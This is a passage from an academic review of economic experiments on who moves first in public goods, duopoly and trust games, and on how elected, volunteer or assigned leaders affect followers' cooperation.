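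*Sequential versus Simultaneous Contributions to Public Goods* (Gächter, Nosenzo and colleagues, 2009) tested Varian's argument with 192 students in Nottingham. Each session lasted 15 rounds, and the computer formed new pairs every round. Players had 17 tokens and stayed in the same role, high-value or low-value, throughout. Each token a player kept was worth 50 points, or 50 pence, and each extra token in the shared account added less benefit as the total grew.

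In half of the sessions, the two players' values were close enough for a high-value player to gain by committing to give nothing. The table shows the results for these sessions.

| | Moving together | Low-value player first | High-value player first |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-value player gives, predicted | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| High-value player gives, observed | 10.5 | 9.4 | 7.7 |
| Low-value player gives, predicted | 0 | 0 | 6 |
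| Low-value player gives, observed | 3.8 | 4.0 | 2.5 |
| Total, observed | 14.3 | 13.3 | 10.2 |
| High-value player earns (points) | about 1,290 | 1,293 | 1,203 |
| Low-value player earns (points) | about 1,310 | 1,269 | 1,228 |

The article does not list earnings for players who moved together, so the figures in the first column are calculated from the payoff formula and the published averages. The same calculation reproduces the other four earnings to within 4 points.

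As Varian's model predicts, total contributions were lowest when the high-value player went first. The p-value for each comparison with the other two arrangements is 0.029, the smallest the test can produce with four independent groups per arrangement.

The players did not divide the giving as predicted. High-value players who went first gave three times as much as the low-value players who followed them, and earned less than high-value players who went second. When the two values were further apart, the order of moves made almost no difference to the total given, as predicted, but high-value players again earned less when they went first.

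Followers' reactions explain why the advantage disappeared. If the high-value player gives nothing, a selfish low-value player should give 6 tokens and earn 890 points, leaving the high-value player with 1,340. If the low-value player retaliates by also giving nothing, both earn 850, so the follower loses 40 points and the first mover loses 490. The follower loses so little because giving the last few tokens earns it only slightly more than keeping them would, while the first mover gets the full benefit of those tokens without giving any.

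In the three arrangements where followers could realistically hold back, they gave less than their most profitable amount in 30 per cent of games. About 60 per cent of these cases came after a first gift of 0 to 2 tokens. Followers also gave more than this amount in 28 per cent of games, but that became rarer with experience, whereas giving too little became more common. Confusion is therefore unlikely to explain why followers held back.

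Gächter and colleagues describe this as punishment, but a conditional cooperator might also match a low gift with another without wanting to punish anyone. The consequence for the first mover is the same in both cases, because the follower doesn't make up the full shortfall.

In the earlier example, suppose the low-value player feels each unit of falling behind the other player as an additional loss of one unit. If the high-value player gives nothing, the low-value player then gives only 3, and the high-value player ends with w + 11.0, less than if both players had moved at the same time.

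The high-value player's best first gift becomes 6.1. The low-value player adds 1.9, and both end with w + 14.7. Going first still benefits the high-value player, but the gain falls from 7.8 to 1.7 and requires providing most of the public good.

### When players choose whether to commit

In the Nottingham experiment, nobody could decline to go first. *Endogenous Move Structure and Voluntary Provision of Public Goods* (Nosenzo and Sefton, 2011) let players determine the order. It used two timing games from Hamilton and Slutsky (1990), and the predictions depend on what a player commits to.

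In the game with observable delay, both players announce whether they will give early or late before either chooses an amount. If they choose the same time, they give simultaneously. Otherwise, the late player sees the early player's gift. For the players with values of 10 and 8, selfish behaviour leads to these payoffs above w, with the high-value player's listed first.

| | Low-value player early | Low-value player late |
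|---|---|---|
| High-value player early | 13.0, 18.4 | 20.8, 8.6 |
| High-value player late | 13.0, 18.4 | 13.0, 18.4 |

The low-value player is never worse off choosing early, and doing so avoids the bad outcome in the top right corner. If the low-value player chooses early, the high-value player cannot gain from going first, so the total should be 10 whatever the high-value player announces.

In the game with action commitment, a player who moves early must choose an amount straight away, without knowing whether the other player will wait. A player who waits sees any early gift before giving. If both wait, they give simultaneously.

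The low-value player now does at least as well by waiting as by committing to any amount. Committing to nothing is no better than waiting if the high-value player waits, and worse if the high-value player has also committed to nothing. If the low-value player waits, the high-value player can commit to nothing and earn w + 20.8.

Nosenzo and Sefton therefore predict the favourable order with observable delay and the harmful order with action commitment. They show that these predictions depend on how much players dislike unequal payoffs. If this dislike is strong enough, both players may wait.

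Participants behaved similarly in both games. Nosenzo and Sefton report that they avoided the order in which a high-value player commits early to a low gift, and tended to delay instead. Arbak and Villeval also summarise the result by saying that most participants delayed their contributions. The harmful order seldom occurred, but contributions were lower when it did, according to the 2009 version of *Endogenous move structure and voluntary provision of public goods*. This is consistent with Varian's account of the damage an early low gift can do.

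In theory, a selfish low-value player in the action commitment game does best by waiting. High-value players also waited, probably mainly because they expected retaliation. In the Nottingham sessions with an imposed order, high-value players earned about 90 points more when both players moved at the same time than when they went first. A high-value player who expected similar reactions would have had no financial reason to commit to a low gift.

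Some high-value players may also have waited because they thought it unfair to leave the cost to someone who valued the good less. Waiting does not by itself show whether a player was cautious or fair-minded, since both kinds of player would wait.

In a more recent theoretical paper, Basso, Jara-Moroni and Zúñiga-Leyton (2025), in *The Role of Endogenous Timing in Public Goods Provision*, analyse the game with observable delay and also predict that players will end up moving together. In their model, nobody wants to follow, because a leader has an incentive to free ride. Players who rush to avoid following and players who wait to avoid retaliation can thus produce the same simultaneous game. (Firms choosing when to set their output face a related timing problem, but their products compete with each other.)

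### When the first mover knows more

Going first works very differently when only the first mover knows how valuable the public good is. In *After You*, by Potters, Sefton and Vesterlund (2005), pairs of players chose between moving simultaneously and letting the informed player go first. The figures below come from the 2003 working paper version.

Each player could keep 40 pence or contribute it. A contribution paid each player 0, 30 or 60 pence, with each value about equally common. Both players first voted on the order of moves, and then the informed player learned the value before deciding whether to contribute. If both had voted for the informed player to move first, the uninformed player saw that decision before making their own. Otherwise, they decided at the same time.

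A selfish informed player who moves at the same time as the other player contributes only when the value is 60 pence. At 30 pence, contributing would benefit the pair but cost the contributor 10 pence. Going first can make contributing worthwhile, because the uninformed player may take it as evidence that the good has some value. The informed player profits if contributing first raises the probability of the other player's contribution by more than 1/3.

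Giving nothing has no such benefit here because it suggests that the good is worthless, so the uninformed player has no reason to make up the shortfall.

Of 432 pairs, 81 per cent chose to move in sequence; 82 per cent of informed players and 99 per cent of uninformed players voted for it. When the informed player contributed first, 85 per cent of uninformed players also contributed, compared with 4 per cent when the informed player gave nothing. At a value of 30 pence, this response turned the informed player's 10-pence loss from contributing into an average gain of about 14 pence.

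Contributions were more than twice as high in pairs that chose to move in sequence as in pairs that moved at the same time, and both players earned about 30 per cent more. Some of this difference is due to which players chose each order. The informed players who later voted against going first had seen fewer of their earlier contributions matched, and some contributed only when the value was 60 pence.

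To remove this selection, Potters and colleagues also imposed each order on separate groups. Moving in sequence then raised contributions by about 50 per cent. Uninformed players copied a contribution 81 per cent of the time, compared with 85 per cent in pairs that had chosen this order, and the difference was not significant. The informed player's willingness to go first therefore seems to have added little to the effect of the contribution itself. Players voted before anyone knew the value, so this willingness could not have revealed anything about it.

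A failed vote had a clearer effect. When players moved simultaneously because they had not agreed on a sequence, 22 per cent of uninformed players contributed, compared with 33 per cent when the experimenters imposed simultaneous moves. Nearly all uninformed players had voted for the sequence, so those in the failed pairs were probably not unusually selfish. They probably gave less because their partner had refused to go first. Vacancies in linear games may discourage players in a similar way.

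### Whether the most capable member should go first

Some projects produce nothing until contributions reach a minimum. A wealthy member who goes first may be tempted to give little, as in Varian's model, if others can make up the shortfall. But if they do not, everyone loses the benefit. *Should Star Performers Lead or Anchor Their Teams?* (Corazzini, Cotton and Longo, 2025) examined such projects with 360 participants in Venice, who played 12 rounds in fixed groups of four. The experimenters imposed the order of moves, so nobody volunteered to go first.

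Three members had 48 tokens each and the fourth, the "star", had 76. Any of 12 projects would succeed if it received 132 tokens. Members earned 2 points for each token they kept. Each token in a successful project gave every member 1 point, and members also received a bonus that depended on the project. Tokens in a failed project were lost.

The star preferred one project. In some groups, the other three members all preferred the same alternative, and in others they had three equally good alternatives.

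| | Star moves first | All move together | Star moves last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds with a successful project, several alternatives (%) | 75.6 | 47.8 | 62.8 |
| Rounds with a successful project, one alternative (%) | 71.1 | 58.9 | 79.4 |
| Star earns, several alternatives (points) | 185.9 | 145.2 | 180.6 |
| Star earns, one alternative (points) | 195.1 | 177.4 | 195.6 |

Corazzini and colleagues conclude that the star should go first when the others have no obvious project to unite behind, because going first shows them which project to support. When there is an obvious project, the star should go last, to see how much is missing and supply it.

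The results support sequential moves in general more strongly than they support this rule. On average, having the star move before or after the others raised the success rate by 19 percentage points (standard error 7). With one alternative, the success rate was only 8 points higher when the star went last than when it went first, and the payoffs did not differ significantly. Each arrangement had 15 groups.

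Stars who went first could have tried to free ride. The other three had 144 tokens between them, enough to fund a project without the star. If each had given 44 tokens to their preferred project, each would have given up 88 points and received 165. Funding the project would therefore have been worthwhile for them even if the star gave nothing, provided they trusted one another to contribute.

Stars did not use the first move to give less. In successful projects, stars who went first gave an average of 61 tokens when there were several alternatives and 50 when there was one. Stars who went last gave almost the same amounts, 61 and 48. The other members did not take full advantage of going first either. They could have left the star to contribute all 76 tokens, but they gave enough that the star did not have to.

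The groups stayed together, so a star who gave nothing in one round would have faced the same people in the next. The risk of falling short of 132 tokens may also have discouraged free riding. Either reason could have led stars to contribute even if they weren't generous. Because the order was imposed, the experiment also doesn't show whether stars who chose to go first would have behaved as well, since those planning to give little might have been the most eager to go first.

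### Telling generosity from free riding

What a selfish player can gain by going first depends on how followers would respond to a smaller contribution. If followers would also give less, a selfish leader may have reason to give a lot. This can happen in a linear game when followers are conditional cooperators, or when uninformed followers take the leader's contribution as evidence of the good's value. A selfish leader has reason to give little if followers would give more to make up the difference.

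In the linear game, r is the amount a follower adds for each extra token from the leader. In Varian's model, r is −1 until the follower gives nothing, so up to that point an extra token from the leader leaves the total unchanged. Followers in the Nottingham experiment reduced their gifts by much less than one token for each extra token from the leader, and when the low-value player went first, they showed no significant response to the size of the leader's gift. First movers were therefore less able to shift the cost to followers than Varian's model implies.

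A large first contribution can be selfish. In *After You*, a selfish informed player could profit from contributing first even when the direct return was below the cost. This benefits both players, so it isn't free riding, but it requires no concern for anyone else. A contribution larger than the leader could expect to recover through the followers' response is stronger evidence of generosity.

A leader can free ride while still giving more than the followers. High-value players in Nottingham gave 7.7 tokens when they went first, and their followers gave 2.5. But high-value players gave 10.5 tokens when both players moved at the same time, so going first seems to have let them give less. To recognise this, a follower would need to know what the leader would have given without the chance to go first.

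Under these conditions, waiting can be the more generous choice. A high-value player who lets the other go first and then raises the total to 10 gives up the chance to leave the other to contribute 8. In a linear game, the same player might show generosity by volunteering to lead.

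## Choosing who moves first in two-player market and trust games

In experiments on competing firms, the first mover profits by leaving less for the second, whereas in the investment game, also called the trust game, the first mover hands over money and hopes to get some back. Both games have only two players, so the second mover doesn't have to guess what other followers will do.

### The market leader's advantage

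Two firms sell the same product. If they make Q units between them, each unit sells for 30 − Q and costs 6 to make, so a firm that makes q units earns

(24 − Q) × q.

A firm whose rival makes x units earns the most by making 12 − x/2 units. When both firms choose at the same time, each makes 8 units and earns 64.

A firm that goes first can make 12 units instead. The rival's most profitable reply is then 6 units. The leader earns 72 and the follower 36, so the leader gains 8 compared with simultaneous play and the follower loses 28. Economists call this Stackelberg leadership. If the firms cooperated and made 6 units each, both would earn 72, the same as the leader and twice as much as the follower.

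The leader profits because the follower has to adjust, as when a high-value player commits early to a small gift. When the firms choose their own timing, the predicted outcome depends on which of Hamilton and Slutsky's two games they play.

With action commitment, where an early mover fixes its output straight away, Hamilton and Slutsky predict that one firm will commit to 12 and the other will wait. Both firms could also commit to 8, but waiting never earns a firm less than committing to 8 and sometimes earns more. Against a rival that commits to 12, for example, a firm earns 36 by waiting and 32 by committing to 8.

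With observable delay, the firms first announce their timing. Going early is always better, since it earns 72 instead of 64 if the rival goes late and 64 instead of 36 if the rival goes early. Both firms should therefore go early and produce 8 units each.

### What firms did when they could commit

Huck, Müller and Normann (1999), in *To commit or not to commit*, tested the action commitment game with students in Berlin. The figures here come from this working paper, and the journal version appeared in 2002. In the main sessions, 30 students played 30 rounds with a new partner each round and could make 3 to 15 units.

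Players committed early 61 per cent of the time, and exactly one firm went first in 47 per cent of the 445 markets. But the leader made 10 or 12 units and the follower chose the most profitable quantity in response in only 5.4 per cent of markets. Both firms made 8 units in 14.4 per cent of markets, or 20.9 per cent if early commitments to 9 units also count. No outcome dominated, and even on this looser count a quarter of markets fitted none of the researchers' categories.

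Players who committed early produced an average of 9.15 units and chose 12 less than 10 per cent of the time. Committing to 12 was risky, because two firms that both did so would earn nothing. Suppose a firm expects a 61 per cent chance that its rival will also commit, to 9.15 units on average, and that the rival will otherwise choose its most profitable reply. The firm's best commitment is then about 8.5 units. Early movers therefore had a selfish reason to stay well below 12, even if they expected every follower to choose the most profitable reply.

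Followers did not yield to the leader. The table shows how followers responded in each half of the experiment and what the leader would have earned, based on Huck and colleagues' regression lines.

| Leader makes | Most profitable reply | Reply, rounds 1–15 | Reply, rounds 16–30 | Leader earns after most profitable reply | Leader earns, rounds 16–30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 9 | 8.7 | 7.2 | 54 | 65 |
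| 8 | 8 | 8.4 | 8.1 | 64 | 63 |
| 10 | 7 | 8.1 | 9.0 | 70 | 50 |
| 12 | 6 | 7.8 | 9.9 | 72 | 25 |

In the second half, followers produced more when the leader had produced more, though a selfish follower should produce less. Leaders noticed this and chose 6 or 7 units in 24 per cent of early moves, up from 10 per cent in the first half. Over the whole experiment, committing to 8 units earned the most, about 59 points, and committing to 12 earned only 33.

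Not every session showed this change. By the second half, followers in two of the three sessions added about two-thirds of a unit for each extra unit from the leader. Followers in the third session started close to the most profitable replies but later made about the same amount whatever the leader did, and leaders there still often chose 10 units. The average slope is a rough estimate because there were only three sessions and one differed this much from the others.

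Carvalho and Santos-Pinto (2013) explain the results without appealing to fairness. In their model, players differ in how many steps ahead they reason about their rival. For realistic numbers of steps, the model rules out Stackelberg leadership and allows first movers to commit to more than 8 units but fewer than 12. Carvalho and Santos-Pinto report that a version in which players also make errors can explain the main features of the data.

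Limited reasoning is a plausible explanation for the decision to commit, because a firm making that decision has to guess what its rival will do. It is a less convincing explanation for followers' choices, because followers could see the leader's output and look up the most profitable reply in a payoff table. Their errors should also have become rarer with practice, but their replies moved further from the most profitable ones.

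### A simpler market

Huck and colleagues ran four more sessions, with 40 students and ten rounds, in which firms could make only 6, 8 or 12 units. This made the game much easier to understand and clashes between two early movers rare, so these clashes could no longer be the main reason leadership failed. Players committed early only 34 per cent of the time. Both firms made 8 units in 45 per cent of markets, while a leader made 12 and the follower 6 in just 5 per cent.

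One firm went first in 94 of the 200 markets. Of these leaders, 27 made 12 units. Ten of their followers made 6 units, the most profitable reply, while 14 made 8 and three made 12, which left both firms with nothing. The share of these followers who resisted by making more than 6 units rose with experience, from 6 of 12 in the first five rounds to 11 of 15 in the last five.

Followers lost little by resisting the leader. A follower who replied to 12 units with 8 instead of 6 gave up 4 points and reduced the leader's earnings by 24. Followers in the Nottingham public goods experiment could also hurt a selfish first mover while giving up little themselves, and they did so too.

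### When firms announced their timing

In *Endogenous Timing in Duopoly*, Fonseca, Müller and Normann (2005) used the same market to test observable delay. They expected the theory to succeed this time because it predicts equal outputs and makes clear who should go first. At Royal Holloway near London, 50 students changed partners every round for 30 rounds, and another 20 played in fixed pairs.

Among players who changed partners, the share announcing early rose from 57 per cent in the first ten rounds to 72 per cent in the last ten. In those last ten rounds, both firms announced early in 55 per cent of markets, only one did in 35 per cent, and neither did in 10 per cent. In fixed pairs, players announced early only about half the time throughout.

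Across all rounds, both firms made exactly 8 units in 16.0 per cent of the rematched markets, almost the same as the 14.4 per cent in the earlier experiment. The predictions for the two games are opposite, but players behaved similarly in both, much as they did when Nosenzo and Sefton used both games to study public goods.

The table shows average outputs when one rematched firm led. The third column applies the formula 12 − x/2 to the leader's average.

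| Rounds | Leader makes | Most profitable reply | Follower makes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 10.6 | 6.7 | 7.8 |
| 11–20 | 10.3 | 6.9 | 8.9 |
| 21–30 | 9.3 | 7.4 | 9.0 |

These leaders knew their rival was waiting, so they did not have to worry about a clash. The fall in their output from 10.6 to 9.3 units is therefore better evidence than the low commitments in Berlin that followers' resistance discouraged leaders.

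Resistance also changed which timing earned the most. At the average outputs of the last ten rounds, two firms that chose the same period earned about 57 points each or slightly more. If they chose different periods, the leader earned about 53 and the follower 51. Each firm therefore did best by choosing the same period as its rival. The published article, *Endogenous timing in duopoly* (2006), describes the players' actual situation as closer to a coordination game with two symmetric solutions than to the game in the theory.

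Fonseca and colleagues also suggest that some people simply prefer to wait. They cite an experiment by Tykocinski and Ruffle in which people often put off a decision even though they learned nothing new by waiting.

### Whether followers resisted volunteers more

In an earlier experiment with the same payoffs, Huck and colleagues had assigned the roles of leader and follower. Assigned leaders produced 10.2 units on average and their followers 8.3. Compared with these followers, those who followed voluntary leaders in the action commitment game punished large outputs more and rewarded small ones more.

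This looks like evidence that followers resent a firm that gives itself the advantage, though part of the difference may come from experience. The assigned roles lasted only ten rounds, whereas the action commitment game lasted 30, and its followers became much more responsive with time.

The first ten rounds at Royal Holloway are a fairer comparison. Followers of voluntary leaders there produced about 1.1 units more than the most profitable reply to their leader's average output, while followers of assigned leaders produced about 1.4 units more. Followers did not resist voluntary leaders more than assigned ones, although the two groups of students were in different countries and the experiments took place years apart.

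A voluntary leader in these games also needs a rival who waits. Followers at Royal Holloway had chosen to go late, while assigned followers had no say. If people who choose to wait are more accepting of a leader, this could hide some resentment of the leader's choice. But people may equally wait in order to respond to an aggressive rival. In the action commitment game, three students almost always waited, and they often matched the leader's output exactly.

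### Volunteering to trust

In the investment game, a large first move helps the other player. Kleine, Königstein and Rozsnyói (2014), in *Voluntary leadership in an experimental trust game*, gave two players 10 units of money each. The first mover sends x units, which the experimenters triple. The second mover then returns y units, up to 10, and the experimenters triple these too. The first mover ends with

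10 − x + 3y

and the second mover with

10 − y + 3x.

If both players send everything, each ends with 30. If the first mover sends everything and gets nothing back, the first mover has nothing and the second mover has 40. A selfish second mover returns nothing, so a first mover who expects this sends nothing. The first mover breaks even if the second mover returns a third of a unit for every unit sent.

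The experimenters assigned the order of moves in some pairs and let one player choose whether to move first or second in the others. That player's partner could not influence the choice, so there was no sorting effect.

Only 16 of the 80 players who had the choice volunteered. They sent 9.1 units on average and got 8.1 back before tripling, while the 20 assigned first movers sent 5.4 and got 4.1 back. Volunteers got almost twice as much back, partly because they had sent more.

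The follow-up by Kleine, Königstein and Rozsnyói (2018), *Voluntary Leadership and Asymmetric Endowments in the Investment Game*, includes these pairs in a Tobit regression that adjusts for the amount sent. Second movers returned an estimated 0.66 units more for each extra unit the first mover sent. For the same amount sent, they returned an estimated 2.65 units less to assigned first movers than to volunteers (standard error 1.27). Because this is a Tobit estimate, the gap in units actually returned was smaller.

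Volunteers sent 3.7 units more than assigned first movers, which at 0.66 per unit would raise returns by about 2.5 units. Returns were 4.0 units higher, so roughly 1.5 units may be a response to the act of volunteering. This estimate assumes that returns rise by the same amount for each extra unit sent. That may not hold, because at least half of the volunteers sent everything they had, and second movers may treat complete trust differently from partial trust.

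Volunteers earned 25.1 units on average, almost as much as the 25.3 earned by players who made their partner go first, yet four-fifths of these players declined to volunteer. They may have disliked the risk of losing everything, or expected, perhaps correctly, that they would have sent less than the volunteers did and got less back.

### When one player is richer

In the 2018 experiment, Kleine and colleagues gave one player 50 units and the other 10. Neither could send or return more than 10 units. The researchers expected volunteering to impress a poor partner less if the volunteer was rich, since a rich player risks at most a fifth of their money. Rich players volunteered 41 per cent of the time, compared with 23 per cent for poor players.

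The final column of the table shows the regression's estimate of returns at the same investment, relative to volunteers with equal endowments.

| First mover | Pairs | Sends | Partner returns | Adjusted difference in returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal, volunteer | 16 | 9.1 | 8.1 | – |
| Equal, assigned | 20 | 5.4 | 4.1 | −2.65 |
| Rich, volunteer | 39 | 6.8 | 5.0 | −2.12 |
| Rich, assigned | 27 | 6.7 | 4.2 | −2.66 |
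| Poor, volunteer | 14 | 6.7 | 6.1 | −1.41 |
| Poor, assigned | 19 | 5.5 | 7.2 | +1.35 |

Rich volunteers got back 2.12 units less than volunteers in pairs with equal endowments. This estimate is significant only at the 10 per cent level, though a simpler comparison of the two groups finds a clearer difference. The pairs with equal endowments came from the earlier experiment, so the two groups played in separate sessions.

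Kleine and colleagues give two reasons for the lower returns. A rich player's decision to go first may be a weaker signal, and a second mover who is already poorer may be less willing to give up money. If a rich player sends all 10 units and the poor partner keeps everything, both end with 40, so a partner who only wants equal earnings would return nothing.

The assigned pairs offer little support for the second reason, because being poorer did not reduce second movers' returns when nobody had volunteered. At the same investment, poor second movers returned almost the same amount to assigned rich players as second movers did in assigned pairs with equal endowments (the estimates are −2.66 and −2.65). A weaker signal is therefore the more likely reason, although the estimates are imprecise.

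The advantage of volunteering over being assigned was 2.65 units with equal endowments and only 0.54 when the rich player went first. It was negative for poor first movers, with volunteers getting back 2.76 units less than assigned players at the same investment.

Kleine and colleagues nevertheless conclude that volunteering also raised returns when endowments were unequal, but the test they rely on cannsupport that conclusion. It tests rich and poor first movers jointly (p = 0.093), and the larger of the two differences is in the opposite direction. The data are consistent with either a small benefit or no benefit for rich volunteers.

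### Harm, benefit and the cost of replying

A market leader can take money from followers, while a trusting first mover gives them some, but this may not fully explain why followers respond differently, because a market leader can also help the follower by making only 6 units. The follower can then earn 80 instead of 64, while the leader's earnings fall from 64 to 60. The leader hopes that the follower will also make 6, so that both earn 72. This move also requires trust, but the leader risks losing less than the first mover in a trust game.

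The simpler market therefore allows a comparison of helpful and harmful first moves within the same game.

| First move | Second mover's reply | Cost to second mover | Effect on first mover | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market leader makes 12 | Makes 8 instead of 6 | 4 | −24 | 14 of 27 (3 more made 12) |
| Market leader makes 6 | Makes 6 instead of 8 | 8 | +12 | 2 of 22 |
| Investor sends 10 | Returns 10 instead of 0 | 10 | +30 | Volunteers got 8.1 back on average |

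Almost all followers took the extra money rather than match a leader who produced 6 units. If people simply repaid help and harm in kind, many more should have matched the leader. So the benefit to the follower cannot by itself explain why investors got so much back.

How much the second mover must give up to reward or resist the first mover explains more. A market follower had to give up 8 points to give the leader 12, whereas a second mover in the investment game could give the first mover 3 units for each unit returned. Resisting an aggressive leader required even less sacrifice, since the follower took 6 points from the leader for each point given up.

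A dislike of unequal earnings gives the same ranking. A follower will resist a leader who produces 12 units if each point of being behind feels like a loss of more than 0.2 points. A second mover will return a full investment between equals only if each point of being ahead feels like a loss of at least 0.25 points. Matching a market leader who produces 6 units requires that loss to be more than 0.4 points, and people generally mind being ahead less than they mind being behind.

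The larger market also fits this account. Followers there could reward a leader who made 6 units by making 7 instead of 9. This lowered their own payoff by 4 points and raised the leader's by 12, the same three-to-one rate as in the investment game. In the second half they made about 7.2 units on average. They also had three times as many rounds to learn that rewarding restraint might benefit them.

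Volunteers with equal endowments got more back than assigned investors who had sent the same amount. Neither cost nor inequality explains the difference, because the second movers in both cases faced the same choice of final earnings. The decision to go first seems to have mattered in itself. It exposed the volunteer to a loss that passing the move to the partner would have avoided. Going early in the observable delay game reveals much less about a firm's motives, because a selfish firm should do it too.

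If second movers reward volunteers for taking this risk, rich volunteers should get a smaller bonus, and they did. But poor volunteers, who could lose everything just like volunteers with equal endowments, got less back than poor players whom the experimenters had made go first. Rich partners may feel more obliged to someone who had no choice. The difference could also be due to chance, since there were 14 volunteers and 19 assigned players, and Kleine and colleagues had made no prediction for this case.

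Markets where firms compete on price could help separate these explanations. Huck and colleagues note that both firms in such markets can earn more when one sets its price first, and they expect leaders to emerge more easily there. An experiment with voluntary and assigned price leaders would show whether followers respond to the leader's choice when leadership benefits followers, without switching from a market to a trust game.

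## Elected, appointed and self-appointed leaders: what makes others accept them

A leader may have influence, which is how far followers change their behaviour in response to the leader, without legitimacy, which is their acceptance that the leader is entitled to lead. In *After You*, uninformed players copied the informed player because that player knew what the public good was worth. In the market games, a firm whose rival had committed to a large output earned the most by cutting its own, even if it thought the rival had no right to go first.

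In *Legitimacy, Communication and Leadership in the Turnaround Game*, Brandts, Cooper and Weber (2014) follow the psychologist Tom Tyler in calling an authority legitimate if the people connected to it believe it is appropriate, proper and just. Experimenters cannot observe this belief directly, so they usually infer it from how people behave under leaders who got the role in different ways.

### How an experiment can detect legitimacy

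Suppose two equally able and generous leaders each contribute 12 tokens, but one was elected and the other was chosen by lottery. If followers give 8 tokens after the elected leader's contribution and 6 after the other's, the extra 2 tokens are a response to how the leader got the role.

Comparing all elected leaders with all randomly chosen ones does not isolate followers' response to a leader's right to lead, because elections could raise contributions in other ways. Voters may choose more capable or more generous people. Winning may make a leader try harder, so that followers see a better example or hear better advice. Followers may also learn about one another from the vote, for example that most of the group wants to cooperate.

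A volunteering signal would not prove legitimacy either, because followers can be grateful to a volunteer without thinking that volunteering gives anyone a right to lead. Followers who fully accept a leader may also keep their tokens because free riding pays, so the lack of a stronger response does not show that they reject the leader.

### Elected leaders who could only send messages

Brandts and colleagues studied leaders in a game where a group does only as well as its least hard-working member. Five players each choose to work 0, 10, 20, 30 or 40 hours, and each earns

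200 − 5 × own hours + B × lowest hours in the group,

where B is a bonus rate, initially 6. If everyone works 40 hours, each player earns 240. If nobody works, each earns 200. A player who works 40 hours while someone else works none earns nothing.

A player who expects the others to work 40 hours does best by working 40 too, so free riding brings no gain here, but players have to trust one another. Suppose a player thinks that either all four others will work 40 hours or at least one will work none. Working 40 hours is then better than not working only if the chance that all four will work is above 5/6. If the four decide independently, each must be about 96 per cent likely to work. Raising the bonus to 10 lowers this figure to 84 per cent. A leader therefore has to convince each member that the others have also been convinced to work.

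The groups first played six rounds without a leader, under payoffs meant to trap them at low effort. For the next 12 rounds, some groups still had no leader, some had one chosen at random and some elected one. The bonus stayed at 6 in some groups of each kind and rose to 10 in others. The leaders' only power was to send messages to their group.

Groups with elected leaders improved significantly more than groups with random leaders. Every group with an elected leader and the higher bonus had a long stretch in which all members worked 40 hours. By comparison, in an earlier experiment by Brandts and Cooper in which leaders could communicate, 9 of 27 groups completely failed to coordinate in the last five rounds.

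Voters tended to choose people who had worked more hours in the first six rounds and had done better in a trivia quiz at the start. Neither trait made a leader more effective. Elected leaders did better because they sent more messages of the kinds that helped groups coordinate. Once Brandts and colleagues controlled for what leaders did, they found no evidence that followers responded differently to elected leaders.

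By the test above, the experiment gives no sign that election made followers more willing to follow. Brandts and colleagues suggest that legitimacy affected the leaders instead, because people who felt properly chosen put more effort into the job. That is plausible, but a leader's sense of being entitled to the role is different from other people's acceptance of it. Voters may also have identified better communicators through some quality that neither the quiz nor earlier effort measured.

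Brandts and colleagues also describe a public goods experiment by Levy and co-authors (2011) that comes closer to showing that followers respond to how a leader is chosen. Players wrote short platforms on how to play the game and then voted. In some groups the winner became the leader, and in others a random member did. The leader suggested a contribution each round. Elected and random leaders suggested similar amounts, but members followed elected leaders' suggestions somewhat more closely, and groups with elected leaders gave more. However, the winners' platforms often explained how the group could cooperate, so members may have followed elected leaders because their plans were better rather than because being elected made them more legitimate.

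### Elections among volunteers

In both of these experiments, an election replaced a random choice from the whole group. Reuben and Timko (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Elected Male and Female Leaders and Team Coordination*, first had members volunteer as candidates. Some teams then voted for a leader, while in others the computer picked a candidate at random. All the leaders were therefore volunteers, so elected and randomly chosen leaders did not differ in whether they had wanted to lead.

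The experiment took place at a university in Guatemala, with 39 teams of five. They played the same game with a bonus of 6, first for eight periods without a leader and then for six leadership terms of three periods each. Players never saw how many hours each of the others had worked. In the first election, voters knew only a candidate's number and chosen profile picture, so they had little chance to select for ability.

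The table shows how often all five members worked 40 hours, and how often members expected everyone to follow the leader's message.

| | Man, by lot | Woman, by lot | Man, elected | Woman, elected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full effort, first term (%) | 30 | 20 | 67 | 17 |
| Full effort, later terms (%) | 37 | 46 | 78 | 75 |
| Expect all to follow, first term (%) | 16 | 20 | 19 | 13 |
| Expect all to follow, later terms (%) | 18 | 22 | 29 | 28 |

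In the first term, elected men did much better than men drawn by lot, although both asked for 40 hours about equally often. This looks like an effect of legitimacy, because the same request from similar people worked better after an election. But the gap is significant only at the 10 per cent level (39 percentage points in the regression, with a standard error of 21), and team members were hardly more likely to expect everyone to follow an elected man than one drawn by lot.

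At first, election helped male leaders but not female leaders, which suggests that a fair procedure alone does not make a leader legitimate. Part of the difference may come from the leaders' written messages, since elected women asked for the highest effort 25 percentage points less often than elected men. The standard error is 20 points, however, so that gap could be chance. Players may also have given the vote less weight when a woman won.

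By the later terms, elected women did as well as elected men. Reuben and Timko explain that teams re-elected unsuccessful men more often than unsuccessful women, so the women who stayed on were more likely to have already succeeded. From the second term on, teams also chose leaders by their results, so the gap between elected leaders and those drawn by lot no longer measures only the effect of the vote.

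### The same decision by a leader or a computer

In *The Influence of Indirect Democracy and Leadership Choice on Cooperation*, Schories (2022) tried to remove these differences in what leaders do. Her leaders made a single decision for the group, and in half the cases the computer ignored it.

In Hamburg, 280 participants in fixed groups of four played ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma, changing partners within their group. Two players who cooperated earned 50 points each, and two who did not earned 40 each. Someone who betrayed a cooperating partner earned 60 and left the partner with 30. Each player then said privately whether the group should switch to a game in which betraying a cooperating partner earned only 48, which made cooperation the best reply to cooperation.

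Half of the participants elected a leader, and a lottery picked the leader for the rest. The leader's preference between the two games took effect half of the time. Otherwise, the computer chose one at random. Everyone learned what the leader had wanted and whether the leader or the computer had made the final choice, and then the groups played ten more rounds. The table shows the percentage of players who cooperated in the first of these.

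| | Leader changed the game | Computer changed it | Leader kept the dilemma | Computer kept it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elected leader | 85 | 69 | 25 | 56 |
| Leader by lot | 80 | 80 | 33 | 68 |

Cooperative players were more likely to want the change, so Schories adjusts for how many players in each column had wanted it. She then measures how much more the change raised cooperation when the leader made the decision than when the computer did, and calls this difference the democracy premium. It is 47 percentage points with elected leaders (standard error 16) and 19 with leaders chosen by lot (standard error 22).

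Schories concludes that election caused the difference, but the two estimates are too imprecise to establish this. They differ by 28 points, and the standard error of that difference is about 27. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because the standard errors seem to treat group members as independent even though they had already played ten rounds together.

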